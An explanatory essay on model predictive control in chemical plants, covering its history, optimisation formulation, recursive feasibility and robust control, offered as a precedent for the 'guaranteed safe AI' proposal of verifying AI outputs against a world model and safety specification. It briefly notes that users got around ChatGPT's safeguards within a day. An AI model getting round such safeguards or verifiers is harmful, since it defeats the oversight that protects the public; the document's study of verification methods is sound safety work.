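# Model predictive control in chemical plants as a precedent for guaranteed safe AI

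## How predictive control runs a plant, and what guaranteed safe AI proposes

In model predictive control (MPC), a computer runs a plant by using a mathematical model to predict how temperatures, pressures and flows will respond to the adjustments the computer could make over the next minutes or hours. It looks for the sequence of adjustments that gives the best predicted result while keeping the plant within its limits. It then makes only the first adjustment, measures what happened, and repeats the calculation. Oil refineries took up the method in the 1970s. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) counted more than 4,600 applications up to 1999, though vendors decided what counted as an application. Of those whose industry was known, two thirds were in refining.

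*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for AI systems, with a mathematical model of the world, a mathematical statement of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. Plant control looks like a precedent because engineers already let computers run dangerous equipment within limits written as inequalities, though how good a precedent it is depends on the details of both approaches.

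### Inputs, outputs and disturbances

*Quadratic Programming Solution of Dynamic Matrix Control (QDMC)*, by the Shell engineers Garcia and Morshedi (1986), describes a controller on a pyrolysis furnace, which heats a stream of process gas as it passes through three zones of a firebox. A controller's manipulated variables, or inputs, are the quantities it sets, here the fuel gas pressures at the burners of the three zones. Its controlled variables, or outputs, are the quantities it has to hold at a target or within limits, here the temperature of the gas stream in each zone.

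The feed rate and the flow of dilution steam also affect the temperatures. Engineers call these measured disturbances because the controller can measure them but cannot change them. They are fairly easy to handle, since the controller can calculate their effect and start to compensate before the temperature moves. Instruments do not pick up some other disturbances, such as a change in fuel quality, so the controller detects those only when a temperature departs from the model's prediction.

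### One control cycle

At the start of each cycle, the controller collects the current values of all inputs, outputs and measured disturbances, together with a status signal for each sensor and valve. If a valve is already wide open, the controller can only close it. If an operator has taken manual control of an input, the controller treats that input as another disturbance.

It then corrects its prediction. The model gave a value for each output at this moment, and the measurement will differ from it by some amount, because no model is exact and because unmeasured things happen. Most of the products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed deal with the difference in about the simplest way possible. They compute a bias

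$$b_k = y^m_k - y_k$$

where $y^m_k$ is the measured output at step $k$ and $y_k$ the predicted one, and add that bias to every prediction of the future. If the model gave 1,500 degrees and the thermometer reads 1,503, the controller assumes that the model will be three degrees low for the rest of the period it looks at. This is the same as assuming that a disturbance of constant size has hit the output and will stay there indefinitely. Qin and Badgwell do not think much of it. They call such schemes ad hoc, and they found only two products that used a Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating the internal state of a system from noisy measurements. Garcia and Morshedi, who used the constant bias at Shell, defend it on the ground that one usually has no other knowledge of what the disturbance will do next.

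Before optimising, the controller also has to determine which parts of the plant it can sensibly control at that moment. For example, two neighbouring trays in a distillation column warm and cool almost together. Pushing their temperatures apart would take enormous valve movements and have very little effect, so commercial packages check for such pairs at every cycle and accept less accurate control of them.

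The controller then solves two optimisation problems. The first sets the steady-state targets, the values at which the inputs and outputs should eventually settle. The controller recomputes these every cycle because a disturbance or an operator's instruction may have changed which steady state is best, or which ones the plant can reach. The second plans a series of input moves that takes the plant from its current state to those targets. The controller sends only the first move to the plant and discards the rest, because by the next cycle it will have fresh measurements and can make a better plan.

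On the furnace, this happened every half minute. The controller calculated three successive moves for each of the three fuel pressures and predicted the temperatures 30 steps ahead, or 15 minutes, which is about how long the furnace needs to settle after a change. In one test, Garcia and Morshedi asked for 3°F more in zone B and 3°F less in zone C at the same time. The fuel pressure in zone B rose to its maximum, and the controller kept it there, with the temperatures off target, until somebody raised the limit. All three temperatures then reached their setpoints.

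### The optimisation problem

Qin and Badgwell found that one general problem describes, at least approximately, the route-planning step in all the products they surveyed. With the bias written in and the usual squared penalties, it is

$$\min_{u,\,s}\;\sum_{j=1}^{P}\Big(\|y_{k+j}-y^{r}_{k+j}\|^2_{Q_j}+\|s_j\|^2_{T_j}\Big)+\sum_{j=0}^{M-1}\Big(\|u_{k+j}-u_s\|^2_{R_j}+\|\Delta u_{k+j}\|^2_{S_j}\Big)$$

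subject to

$$x_{k+j}=f(x_{k+j-1},u_{k+j-1}),\qquad y_{k+j}=g(x_{k+j},u_{k+j})+b_k$$

$$y_{\min}-s_j\le y_{k+j}\le y_{\max}+s_j,\qquad s_j\ge 0$$

$$u_{\min}\le u_{k+j}\le u_{\max},\qquad \Delta u_{\min}\le\Delta u_{k+j}\le\Delta u_{\max}$$

Here $u$ stands for the plant's inputs, $y$ for its outputs and $x$ for its internal state. The notation $\|e\|^2_Q$ means $e^{T}Qe$, a sum of squared errors weighted by the matrix $Q$.

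The first line is the objective, which adds up four conflicting penalties. They apply to outputs that stray from the desired path $y^r$, outputs that exceed their limits, inputs that end up away from their steady-state target $u_s$, and abrupt moves $\Delta u$. An engineer tunes the controller largely by choosing the four sets of weights on these penalties.

The model consists of the functions $f$ and $g$. The function $f$ gives the next state from the present state and input, and $g$ gives the outputs that instruments would read in that state. Every prediction comes from these two functions, so any claim that a plan respects the limits is directly about the model, and it applies to the plant only to the extent that the model is accurate.

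The input limits are hard constraints, but the slack variables $s_j$ let an output go past its limit in exchange for a penalty. The limits on $\Delta u$ keep the controller from opening a valve too far in a single step.

$P$ is the prediction horizon, the number of future steps over which the controller predicts and checks limits, and $M$ is the number of steps over which it plans moves. Engineers usually make $P$ long enough for the effects of all the planned moves to die down. The problem does not cover what happens after step $P$, and some controllers do not check every step before it. On the furnace, Garcia and Morshedi applied the temperature limits at only ten of the 30 predicted steps, starting from the third or the fifth. Their general reason for leaving out the earliest steps is that some outputs first move the wrong way when an input changes, and a controller required to correct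 them at once may have to make violent moves.

If the model is linear and the penalties are squared, the optimization problem is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimizes a bowl-shaped cost within linear limits. Standard software solves such problems reliably, which is a large part of why predictive control was practical on the computers of the 1980s.

### Where the controller sits

An MPC controller usually sends targets to simpler control loops, which move the valves. Qin and Badgwell describe a hierarchy with four layers. At the top, an optimiser for the whole plant calculates the most profitable steady conditions for each unit about once a day. Below it, a local optimiser refines those conditions for its own unit roughly every hour. The MPC controller runs about once a minute and moves the unit from one set of conditions to the next without crossing limits. At the bottom, the simple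 loops run every second and hold individual flows, pressures, temperatures and levels at the values they receive from above.

Those bottom loops are mostly PID controllers, a much older device that sets a valve from the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. On the furnace, the MPC controller chose a fuel pressure and ordinary loops adjusted the gas flow until the burner had that pressure. Before MPC, engineers had to build the minute-by-minute layer as well out of PID loops, timing blocks and switches that picked the higher or lower of two signals. Qin and Badgwell remark that it was often hard to translate what one wanted from a unit into a structure of that sort. MPC replaced the lot with one calculation. (The safety system that shuts a unit down in an emergency is separate equipment and belongs to none of these layers.)

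An MPC controller therefore works on a plant that other controllers already regulate. It mostly adjusts the setpoints of control loops that were tuned years ago, and its own targets come from an optimiser that accounts for the plant's economics.

### Why refineries invented it

The reason was that a process unit usually earns most where several limits meet. For example, the feed rate may be as high as the pumps allow, the temperature as high as the metal can stand, and the product only just pure enough to sell. Qin and Badgwell conclude that a successful controller for this industry has to keep the plant as close as possible to its limits without violating them. The control theory that universities taught in the 1960s had worked in aerospace, but it generally did not account for limits. It also worked best with accurate models from physics, which are expensive to write for a unique refinery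 unit whose catalyst ages.

Steadier operation is profitable mainly because it lets a plant run closer to its limits. Suppose that a temperature must not exceed 1,600 degrees and that it varies by 25 degrees around its setpoint. The operator has to aim for 1,575. If a better controller cuts the variation to three degrees, the operator can aim for 1,597 and gain whatever the extra 22 degrees are worth. A difference of about that size occurred in an early Shell trial, according to the trade magazine Control Global. A disturbance lowered a furnace's outlet temperature by two or three degrees under the new controller, whereas a PID controller would normally have let it fall by 25 to 30. So limits entered the mathematics of plant control because running near them was profitable, though people now cite the method for its safety properties.

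Two groups developed model predictive control independently. One was Jacques Richalet and his colleagues, associated with the French firm Adersa, who presented their method in 1976 together with software named IDCOM, for "identification and command". The method guided each output along a smooth path towards its setpoint and checked the limits while searching for good inputs. They had tried it on a distillation column at a catalytic cracker (the unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products), on a steam generator and on a PVC plant. The reported gains were $150,000 a year from the column and $220,000 a year in energy savings at the PVC plant.

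The other group was at Shell, where the engineer Charles Cutler had outlined dynamic matrix control (DMC) in a 1969 thesis proposal. *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025) includes the proposal and his letters. Cutler proposed a controller that would move its inputs "on the basis of a profit criterion" and approach a limit without overshooting it. DMC records how each output responds over time to a unit step in each input. It then treats the plant as linear, scaling and adding those responses to predict the effect of any combination of moves. In 1973 a strike left Cutler shut inside a New Orleans refinery for three or four months. He managed the catalytic cracking department and had nobody to ask for permission, so he wrote the program and tried it. Skogestad and Adams give him sole credit. But in an interview with Larson, in *2022 Control Process Automation Hall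 of Fame*, his colleague Brian Ramaker says that he programmed the controller himself in a couple of days, and that a new employee, David Prett, then solved the remaining problem of making it respect the limits.

Prett's solution was something of a patch. When a predicted input came too near its limit, the program added an equation that pushed it back. In 1983 Cutler and two colleagues at Shell presented QDMC, which expressed the limits as linear inequalities and solved the problem with a quadratic programming routine. This matters for guarantees because DMC treated a predicted violation as an error to make small, like a missed setpoint, whereas a quadratic program with hard inequalities rejects every plan that violates them, however well the plan does otherwise. Shell solved problems this way with up to 12 inputs and 12 outputs. By 1999 one vendor reported a single olefins plant controller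 with 283 inputs and 603 outputs, and in 2010 Cutler described one on a Saudi ammonia plant that ran every ten seconds and needed less than half a second to compute.

### What guaranteed safe AI proposes

Dalrymple and colleagues object to how developers assess AI systems today. Developers test a model and hire people to attack it, which does uncover faults, but finding none does not show that the model has none. The paper's example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before its release and whose safeguards users got around within a day. Its 17 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, want dangerous AI systems to meet a standard closer to that for aircraft and nuclear plants, whose developers have to show that the risk is below a stated level.

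Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches that share three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. It has to predict what would happen if the system took a given action, in enough detail to express the harms that people care about. It also has to represent its own uncertainty, including uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier takes the AI system, or one of its outputs, and produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that the specification holds according to the world model. Each part has a range of levels, from leaving it out entirely to versions that nobody yet knows how to build.

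One of the paper's examples is screening DNA and similar sequences before synthesis. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. The specification rules out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or toxin, and allows those that could benefit human health. Given a sequence, the AI system can verify whether the risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound.

The formal definition requires a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from these three parts and meets three criteria:

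1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. It may be a proof certificate, a bound on a probability, a guarantee that holds in the limit of more computation, or something comparable.
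3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that bear on the specification and, where feasible, over-approximates them conservatively.

An over-approximate prediction covers every outcome that could happen and probably some that could not. Including impossible outcomes makes the system too cautious, which is less harmful than missing a possible one.

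The phrase "with respect to the world model" limits what the second criterion can deliver. The verifier compares two pieces of mathematics and does not check whether the real world behaves like the model. Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the verifier proves a system safe for $n$ steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. They would then expect the system to be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If the chance of error is one in a thousand per step, that lower bound is about 90 per cent after a hundred steps and about 37 per cent after a thousand. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the third criterion, which is also much the hardest to meet for a system that talks to people or acts in the economy.

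The proposal sets no requirements for the AI itself, which can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the assurance comes from checking the AI's output rather than from how the AI produced it. In the basic architecture, the AI has no direct access to the world, and the verifier must approve every output before it is used.

Much of this proposal resembles the furnace's control system. The functions $f$ and $g$ serve as a world model, and the inequalities on temperature and pressure are a narrow safety specification. The solver does part of a verifier's job by rejecting every plan that breaks the hard limits, although in MPC the same calculation also produces the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize the similarity, at least in general terms. They say that writing safety specifications is already routine in the design of automatic controllers, and they mention proofs that a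 controller will keep a physical system inside a safe region. When refinery engineers hand a furnace over to a predictive controller, are they relying on the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues want for AI?

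## Recursive feasibility: a safe plan now must leave a safe plan later

A predictive controller rejects every plan that breaks a hard limit within the prediction horizon. But it can still accept a plan that ends just inside the limit, in a state from which no adjustment will keep the plant within that limit. At some later cycle, the optimisation problem then has no solution and the controller has no move to send.

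A made-up reactor shows how this happens. The reaction inside it gives off heat, and it runs faster the hotter it gets. Let $x$ be the temperature's distance above its target, and let $u$ be the change in heating from its usual level, so that a negative $u$ means extra cooling. Suppose that

$$x(k+1)=1.5\,x(k)+u(k),\qquad |u(k)|\le 1,\qquad |x(k)|\le 4$$

Without control, any deviation from the target temperature grows by half at every step. The cooling system can remove at most one unit per step, and the temperature must stay within four units of the target.

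Suppose a controller with a one-step horizon starts at $x=2.2$. Even with full cooling at every step, the temperature rises to 2.3, 2.45, 2.675, 3.01 and then 3.52. These are all within the limit, so until it reaches 3.52 the controller always finds a plan that satisfies its constraints. From 3.52, full cooling leads to 4.28, which is over the limit, so no allowed plan exists. Failure was already unavoidable at 2.2, when the temperature was only a little over halfway to its limit.

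The reason is easiest to see by measuring the temperature from 2. Under full cooling

$$x(k+1)-2=1.5\,\big(x(k)-2\big)$$

so any excess over 2 grows by half at each step, and weaker cooling makes it grow faster. Every start above 2 therefore crosses 4 sooner or later. From a start at or below 2, the input $u=-x/2$ keeps the temperature exactly where it is and never asks for more than one unit of cooling. The cold side works the same way. The controller can hold the reactor within its limits for ever if $|x|\le 2$, and from no other state.

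A longer horizon lets the controller detect the problem sooner. With six steps, it would find immediately that it has no plan from 2.2. But it would still accept a start at 2.1, where failure is also inevitable but takes longer. For any finite horizon, some starts slightly above 2 pass the check.

Nikolaou's *Model Predictive Controllers* describes a 1968 paper in which Rafal and Stevens controlled a distillation column with a horizon of only one step, because their computer could not handle a longer one. They knew that the best move for one step might not be the best overall. A verifier for an AI system would have the same weakness if it approved each output only because the world model predicted no harm over the next few steps.

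### Feasible, invariant, recursively feasible

Control theorists usually write $N$ for the prediction horizon and let the plan contain $N$ moves. A state is feasible for horizon $N$ if some sequence of $N$ allowed inputs keeps every predicted state within the limits and meets the problem's other constraints. For the reactor with $N=1$, every state with $|x|$ up to 3.33 is feasible.

A set $S$ of states is invariant under a control law $\kappa$ if $f(x,\kappa(x))$ is in $S$ whenever $x$ is, so the system never leaves $S$ once inside. A slightly weaker condition, called control invariance or viability, requires only that each state in $S$ has some allowed input that keeps the next state in $S$. Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann (2014), in *Stability and feasibility of state constrained MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*, call the largest viable set within the limits the viability kernel,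 and note that the limits generally allow many more states than the kernel contains. In the reactor, the limits allow $|x|\le4$ and the kernel is $|x|\le2$.

Recursive feasibility is a property of the controller and the plant together. *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013) defines it as the existence of a set $A$ of feasible states such that, if the controller applies the first input of its optimal plan at any state in $A$, the next state is also in $A$. If the plant starts in $A$, the controller therefore has a plan at every later step.

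This depends on what the controller does, not only on what it could do. Suppose that cooling is expensive and the one-step controller minimises $x(k+1)^2+3u(k)^2$. Its best input is $-0.375x$, which is so weak that the deviation still grows by an eighth at each step. Starting from $x=1$, the deviation passes 2 at the sixth step, although the controller could have stopped the growth at any earlier step. Five steps later, no feasible plan exists.

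If the temperature limit is lowered from 4 to 2, the edge of the viability kernel, the same controller always has a feasible plan. From $x=1$ the temperature climbs to 2, where the limit forces the controller to cool as hard as it can, and stays there. This controller is recursively feasible but not stable. Stability means that the state converges to the target, and that a state which starts near the target remains near it.

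Satisfying the constraints over one horizon is much weaker than recursive feasibility, because it concerns only a single plan. From the start at 2.2, a violation is eventually unavoidable, yet a plan can still satisfy the constraints over any horizon of up to five steps.

### The shifted plan

The standard remedy is to require every plan to end in a terminal set. The designer picks a set that lies within the limits and is invariant under a known control law that respects the input limits. For the reactor, the set $|x|\le1$ and the law $u=-x$ work. Inside the set, the law uses at most one unit of heating or cooling, and the next state is $1.5x-x=0.5x$, so the deviation halves at every step.

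Suppose that at step $k$ the controller has found a plan $u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}$ that takes the plant through the predicted states $x_0,x_1,\dots,x_N$, with $x_N$ in the terminal set. It applies $u_0$, and the plant moves to $x_1$. The controller can now write down a new plan without optimising anything. It drops the move it has just made, keeps the others, and adds one move from the terminal law $\kappa_f$ at the end:

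$$(u_0,u_1,\dots,u_{N-1})\;\longrightarrow\;(u_1,\dots,u_{N-1},\kappa_f(x_N))$$

The states $x_1$ to $x_N$ were within the limits in the old plan, so they are within the limits in the new one. The added move respects the input limits because the terminal law does. The move takes $x_N$ to another state in the terminal set, because the set is invariant under that law. The new plan therefore meets every constraint, including the terminal one, and the problem at step $k+1$ is feasible. The same argument applies at every later step.

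If the reactor starts at 1.7 and the horizon is three steps, full cooling takes it to 1.55, 1.325 and then 0.9875, the last of which is just inside the terminal set. One step later, at 1.55, the shifted plan cools fully twice more and then applies $u=-0.9875$, which brings the temperature to 0.494. If the reactor starts at 2.2, no plan of any length ends in the terminal set, so the controller has no solution at the first step, when an operator may still be able to respond another way.

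The controller will usually find a better plan than the shifted one, and it may never use the terminal law at all. The proof needs only that the shifted plan exists. The adopted plan need not be optimal, because any plan that meets the constraints ends in the terminal set and can be shifted in the same way. Grüne, in *NMPC without terminal constraints*, calls this version strong feasibility, meaning that the next state stays in the set whichever admissible plan the controller follows. This helps when the solver has to stop before finding the best plan.

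With a suitable objective, the shifted plan also gives a proof of stability. Suppose each step has cost $x^2+u^2$. Under the terminal law, a step from $x$ has cost $2x^2$ and each later step has a quarter of the cost of the one before, so the total future cost is $8x^2/3$. If the objective includes $8x_N^2/3$ as the cost of the plan's final state, the shifted plan's cost equals the old plan's cost minus the cost of the step already taken. The best new plan has at most the cost of the shifted one, so the optimal cost falls at every step by at least the cost of the step just taken. Since the optimal cost cannot fall below zero, the step costs must shrink towards zero, and $x$ converges to the target. Control theorists call a quantity that falls in this way a Lyapunov function.

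Grüne states the general condition for a terminal cost $F$ and a step cost $\ell$. For each $x$ in the terminal set there must be an allowed input $u$ that keeps the next state in the set and satisfies

$$F(f(x,u))-F(x)\le-\ell(x,u)$$

The requirement to stay in the set provides recursive feasibility, and the inequality provides stability, so a designer who cares only about staying within the limits can leave out the inequality.

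### What the proof assumes

The argument is short, but it uses a good many assumptions:

1. The model is exact, so that $f$ gives the plant's true next state.
2. The controller knows the present state exactly. Instruments measure only some of the quantities that make up the state, and the controller has to estimate the rest.
3. No disturbance acts on the plant, apart from any that the model predicts exactly.
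4. The first problem is feasible. From a start with no feasible plan, the theorem guarantees nothing.
5. The terminal set really lies within the limits and really is invariant under the terminal law, with inputs that the actuators can deliver.
6. The limits, the model and the terminal set are the same at the next step. If an operator lowers a limit or a valve sticks, the old plan may no longer be acceptable.
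7. At every step, the controller has a feasible plan ready in time, either a new one from the solver or the shifted one.

With an exact model, an exact state and no disturbances, the plant is at $x_1$ when the next cycle begins. If it is anywhere else, the old plan starts from the wrong state, and the shifted version may break a limit. Grüne calls this idealized case nominal MPC and says it assumes the mismatch between model and plant is small enough to neglect. Robust MPC, which assumes a bound on the disturbance instead of exactness, needs a more careful version of the same proof.

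The proof also assumes that the controller predicts the same future at step $k+1$ as it did at step $k$. This holds automatically with one exact model that steps forward from each state to the next, but the bias correction in commercial controllers breaks the assumption. When the bias changes, a plan that met the limits a minute ago may appear to violate them.

The problem is worse with some models learned from data. In *Robust Multi-step Model Predictive Control with Guaranteed Stability*, Steffen and Cannon (2026) study controllers that use one model to predict one step ahead, another to predict two steps ahead, and so on. Such models can be more accurate over long horizons than a single model applied repeatedly to its own predictions, because errors build up less. But the four-step model, run now, and the three-step model, run at the next step, may give different ranges for the same future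 moment. The plan can then pass its check now and fail the next one, even though the plant has done nothing unexpected. Steffen and Cannon let the controller keep the earlier prediction. If a valid bound from the previous cycle showed that the temperature would be acceptable at a given time, a looser bound from the present cycle does not undo that. If the plan's final state is what fails the check, their method shortens the horizon. They prove that the resulting controller is recursively feasible. A safe AI system with a learned world model would need something similar if forecasts made at successive steps disagreed about the same future moment.

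### A longer horizon or a larger terminal set

A terminal constraint makes the controller reject some states from which it could have held the plant. In the reactor one can calculate exactly how many. Full cooling is the quickest way down, and after $N$ steps of it a start at $x_0$ has reached

$$x_N=2-1.5^{N}(2-x_0)$$

The plan has to end at or below 1, so the feasible starts are

$$|x_0|\le 2-1.5^{-N}$$

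For several horizons, the table gives the largest feasible start with this terminal set, with no terminal condition, and with a requirement that the plan end exactly at the target.

| Horizon $N$ | No terminal condition | Plan ends with $\lvert x\rvert\le1$ | Plan ends at $x=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2.59 | 1.70 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 2.26 | 1.87 | 1.74 |
| 10 | 2.03 | 1.98 | 1.97 |

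Without a terminal condition, the controller accepts some starting states from which it cannot keep the reactor within limits, and lengthening the horizon eliminates these only gradually. With either terminal condition, it can keep the reactor within limits from every state it accepts, but it also rejects some safe states. The choice of terminal set hardly matters at ten steps but matters a good deal at three, where the controller with the set $|x|\le1$ rejects every starting state between 1.70 and 2.

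A designer can recover those starts with a longer horizon, which makes the optimisation problem larger in every cycle, or with a larger terminal set. If the terminal set is the whole viability kernel, $|x|\le2$, a one-step horizon is enough to accept every start from which the controller can keep the plant within its constraints. This is seldom possible for a real plant. Boccia and colleagues write that computing viable sets is typically difficult, if not impossible, for complex systems. Designers therefore often settle for a small set around the target where a simple law is known to work, or for the target itself, which is trivially invariant because the right constant input keeps the plant there.

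A controller needs very little look-ahead if a good safe set can be computed in advance. *Safe-by-Design* (Olucak, Castello B. de Oliveira and Cunis, 2025) cites methods that use precomputed invariant sets to cut the horizon to a single step. The paper's own method shrinks the horizon to an instant. It computes an approximate safe set and cost function offline, so the controller solves only a small quadratic program at each moment. In simulations, it turned a spacecraft through large angles without pointing sensitive instruments, such as telescopes, in forbidden directions. The controller doesn't need to look further ahead because the offline calculation has already established that a safe continuation exists from every state in the set.

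### Where the result came from

Refineries ran predictive controllers for many years before anyone proved this. The 1978 paper by Richalet and his colleagues has "heuristic" in its title. Nikolaou writes that MPC was in successful use almost two decades before a rigorous stability proof for constrained MPC appeared.

He counts a 1993 paper by Rawlings and Muske among the pivotal ones. They had the controller choose a finite number of moves but evaluated its objective over an infinite future, assuming the inputs would stay at their steady values after the planned moves. For an unstable plant like the reactor, the plan also had to bring the unstable part of the state to zero by the end of the planned moves. Nikolaou's two decades seem to leave out Keerthi and Gilbert, who in 1988 proved stability for a broad class of constrained nonlinear systems, using plans that end at the target.

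*Constrained model predictive control*, a 2000 survey by David Mayne, Rawlings, Scokaert and colleagues, gave the conditions their present form. Grüne thinks it was probably the first paper to systematically develop the conditions that the stability proof needs, and he describes its framework as the standard one.

So the theory came later and explained when a method that already worked could be relied on. This is a mixed precedent for guaranteed safe AI. Plants used the controllers before there was a proof, so their early record is not evidence that proofs kept the plants safe.

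### Doing without terminal conditions

Engineers often leave terminal conditions out of practical controllers, and some theorists think they are right to. Grüne complains that the literature gives the impression that nothing can be proved without them. His motivating example is a simulated swarm of 64 points in a plane that must gather at one place and then travel past three round obstacles to another, without coming too close to each other or going too fast. The controller looked only six steps of 0.02 seconds ahead and had no terminal condition, and the swarm completed the task. With a terminal condition, the controller would have needed either a terminal set covering a large region, obstacles included, or a much longer horizon.

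The simulation is persuasive evidence that the method is convenient, but weaker evidence for its guarantees. Grüne only conjectures that the swarm satisfies the condition that would explain why the controller never ran out of plans, and he says he has not checked this rigorously.

Without a terminal condition, the controller accepts fewer starting states as the horizon grows. If the feasible set stops shrinking at some horizon $N_0$, then any horizon of $N_0+1$ or more gives strong feasibility. After one move, the rest of the plan is still feasible from the new state, so that state is feasible for a horizon one step shorter. The two horizons have the same feasible set, so the new state is feasible for the full horizon too. Grüne works this out for an object on a line whose position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1, with an acceleration of at most $\bar u$. The sets stop shrinking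 once $N_0$ reaches $1/\bar u+1$, rounded up, which is 11 steps for an acceleration limit of 0.1.

The reactor does not meet this condition. Without a terminal set, its feasible starts are $|x|\le2+2\cdot1.5^{-N}$, a range whose limit shrinks towards 2 as the horizon $N$ grows but never reaches it. With a horizon of ten steps, the controller still accepts a start at 2.02, even though it is bound to fail eventually from there.

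Another argument does cover the reactor, and it relies on the objective. If the objective penalises distance from the target, a plan with a long enough horizon will spend most of its time close to the target. Near the target there is a region in which the controller could hold the plant, so a plan that enters this region has a safe continuation, even though no constraint required it to enter. Boccia and colleagues prove this for linear systems with bounded, convex limits and a quadratic objective, provided that some control law can stabilise the system when the limits are ignored. For any closed set of starts strictly inside the viability kernel, some finite horizon is enough for both recursive feasibility and stability. In the reactor, this means that for any margin below 2, however small, some horizon works for all starts that keep that margin.

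Grüne's estimates of how long the horizon must be depend on a constant $\gamma$. They assume that, from any state, the optimal cost over any horizon is at most $\gamma$ times the minimum cost of a single step from that state. With $\gamma=10$, an older argument requires a horizon of more than 90 steps, and a better one requires about 45. Close to the edge of the viability kernel, the required $\gamma$ grows without limit because getting back from it takes longer and longer.

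Boccia and colleagues computed the shortest horizon that worked for a system with two state variables, one of which doubles at each step if left alone. For that variable, the edge of the kernel is at 1. Starting from 0.9 or 0.99 required six steps, starting from 0.999 required seven, and each further nine added about three steps, up to 16 at 0.999999. The required horizon grew far more slowly than their general bound, which grows more than tenfold when the distance to the edge shrinks tenfold. Long horizons seem to work better in practice than the proofs can show, at least in an example this small.

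Mayne took the opposite view in 2013, in a paper whose title calls it an apologia for stabilising terminal conditions. He argues that some design requirements make a terminal constraint necessary, whether explicit or implicit. The constraint is implicit if the penalty on the final state is so heavy, and the permitted starts so restricted, that the best plan ends in the terminal set anyway. One such requirement is that every start feasible with a shorter horizon is also feasible with a longer one. In the reactor table, the range of feasible starts grows with the horizon when there is a terminal set and shrinks when there isn't. This requirement gives recursive feasibility directly. After one move, the rest of the plan is feasible for $N-1$ steps from the new state. The requirement makes that state feasible for $N$ steps too, so the controller always has a plan.

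The two sides disagree more about which work is worth doing than about the mathematics. Both need a region near the target where the controller can hold the plant. The argument from the objective requires only that this region exists, whereas a terminal constraint requires the designer to find it. Boccia and colleagues object that the constraint may also reduce the operating range considerably.

For someone who has to certify a controller, Mayne's position looks stronger. With a known terminal set, each plan that meets the constraints proves that the plant, as modelled, can stay within its limits indefinitely. A separate program can check this by running the model forward $N$ steps and testing whether the final state is in the set. Without a terminal set, the plan proves only that the next $N$ steps are acceptable, and the rest of the guarantee depends on an earlier analysis showing that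 the horizon is long enough. For a complicated plant, the constants in that analysis may be as hard to find as the terminal set.

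## Robust and tube-based control: guarantees against bounded disturbances

The shifted-plan proof fails when the plant's state differs from the model's prediction, which in a real plant happens at every step. Robust MPC replaces the assumption of an exact model with a bound on the error. The designer specifies a set $W$ of possible disturbances, and the controller must keep the plant within its limits at every future step for any sequence of disturbances from $W$. The controller has to act before the disturbance occurs and can only measure the plant's resulting state afterwards.

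This guarantee does not depend on probabilities. It holds for any disturbance in $W$, whether it occurs every minute or once a century, but does not extend to one just outside $W$. Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to over-approximate in the same way. Robust control theory takes $W$ as given, and finding a set that actually covers every disturbance is a separate problem.

### The disturbed reactor

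Suppose that the made-up reactor also receives a push $w$ at each step, perhaps because the coolant arrives a little warmer or colder than usual:

$$x(k+1)=1.5\,x(k)+u(k)+w(k),\qquad |w(k)|\le0.1$$

The limits are still $|u|\le1$ and $|x|\le4$. With full cooling and the worst disturbance, the temperature follows

$$x(k+1)-1.8=1.5\,\big(x(k)-1.8\big)$$

so any excess over 1.8 grows by half at each step. From a start at or below 1.8, the controller can always find an input that keeps the next state at or below 1.8, whatever the disturbance. The range of states from which it can hold the reactor has therefore shrunk from $|x|\le2$ to $|x|\le1.8$. Control theorists call the new range robustly control invariant, because some allowed input keeps the next state inside it for every disturbance in $W$.

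The loss at each end of the range is twice the disturbance bound. If the bound is $\bar w$ instead of 0.1, the range is $|x|\le2-2\bar w$ as long as $\bar w\le2/3$. Above that, no range is left, because the controller cannot predict where in an interval of width $2\bar w$ the next temperature will fall, and that interval no longer fits inside $|x|\le2-2\bar w$. Better planning would not help, since the cooling system is too weak for a disturbance of that size.

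This takes a few lines of algebra for the reactor. In *Feasible Model Predictive Control with Bounded Disturbances*, Hovd (2006) shows how to calculate such regions for constrained linear systems in general and uses them to build a very simple robust controller.

### Why a fixed plan fails

The obvious way to make a predictive controller robust is to check its plan against every possible disturbance. The controller picks a sequence of inputs, works out the range of temperatures that could result at each future step, and rejects the sequence if any of those temperatures is over the limit.

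This fails badly for the reactor. If the inputs are fixed in advance, nothing counteracts a disturbance once it has occurred, and its effect grows by half at every step. After $N$ steps, the temperature could be anywhere within

$$0.1\,(1+1.5+\dots+1.5^{N-1})=0.2\,(1.5^N-1)$$

of the predicted value. That is about 1.3 after five steps and 11.3 after ten, although the limit is only 4. From eight steps onwards no plan passes the check, even if the reactor starts exactly at its target. If the plan also has to end within the range that the controller can hold, the longest usable horizon is five steps.

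Yet holding the reactor near its target is easy, because a controller that measures the temperature at every step will correct a small deviation long before it grows to 11. The calculation is pessimistic because it leaves out those future corrections. A robust controller with a long horizon has to account for them in its predictions.

### Planning over policies

The exact solution is to optimise over policies, where a policy $\pi$ is a sequence of rules $\mu_0,\mu_1,\dots$ that give the input as a function of the state at each future step. Min-max MPC chooses the policy whose worst-case cost is lowest:

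$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{w_0,\dots,w_{N-1}\in W}\;\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\ell\big(x_i,\mu_i(x_i)\big)+F(x_N)$$

For all the disturbance sequences, every state and input must stay within its limits, and the final state must lie in a robustly invariant terminal set.

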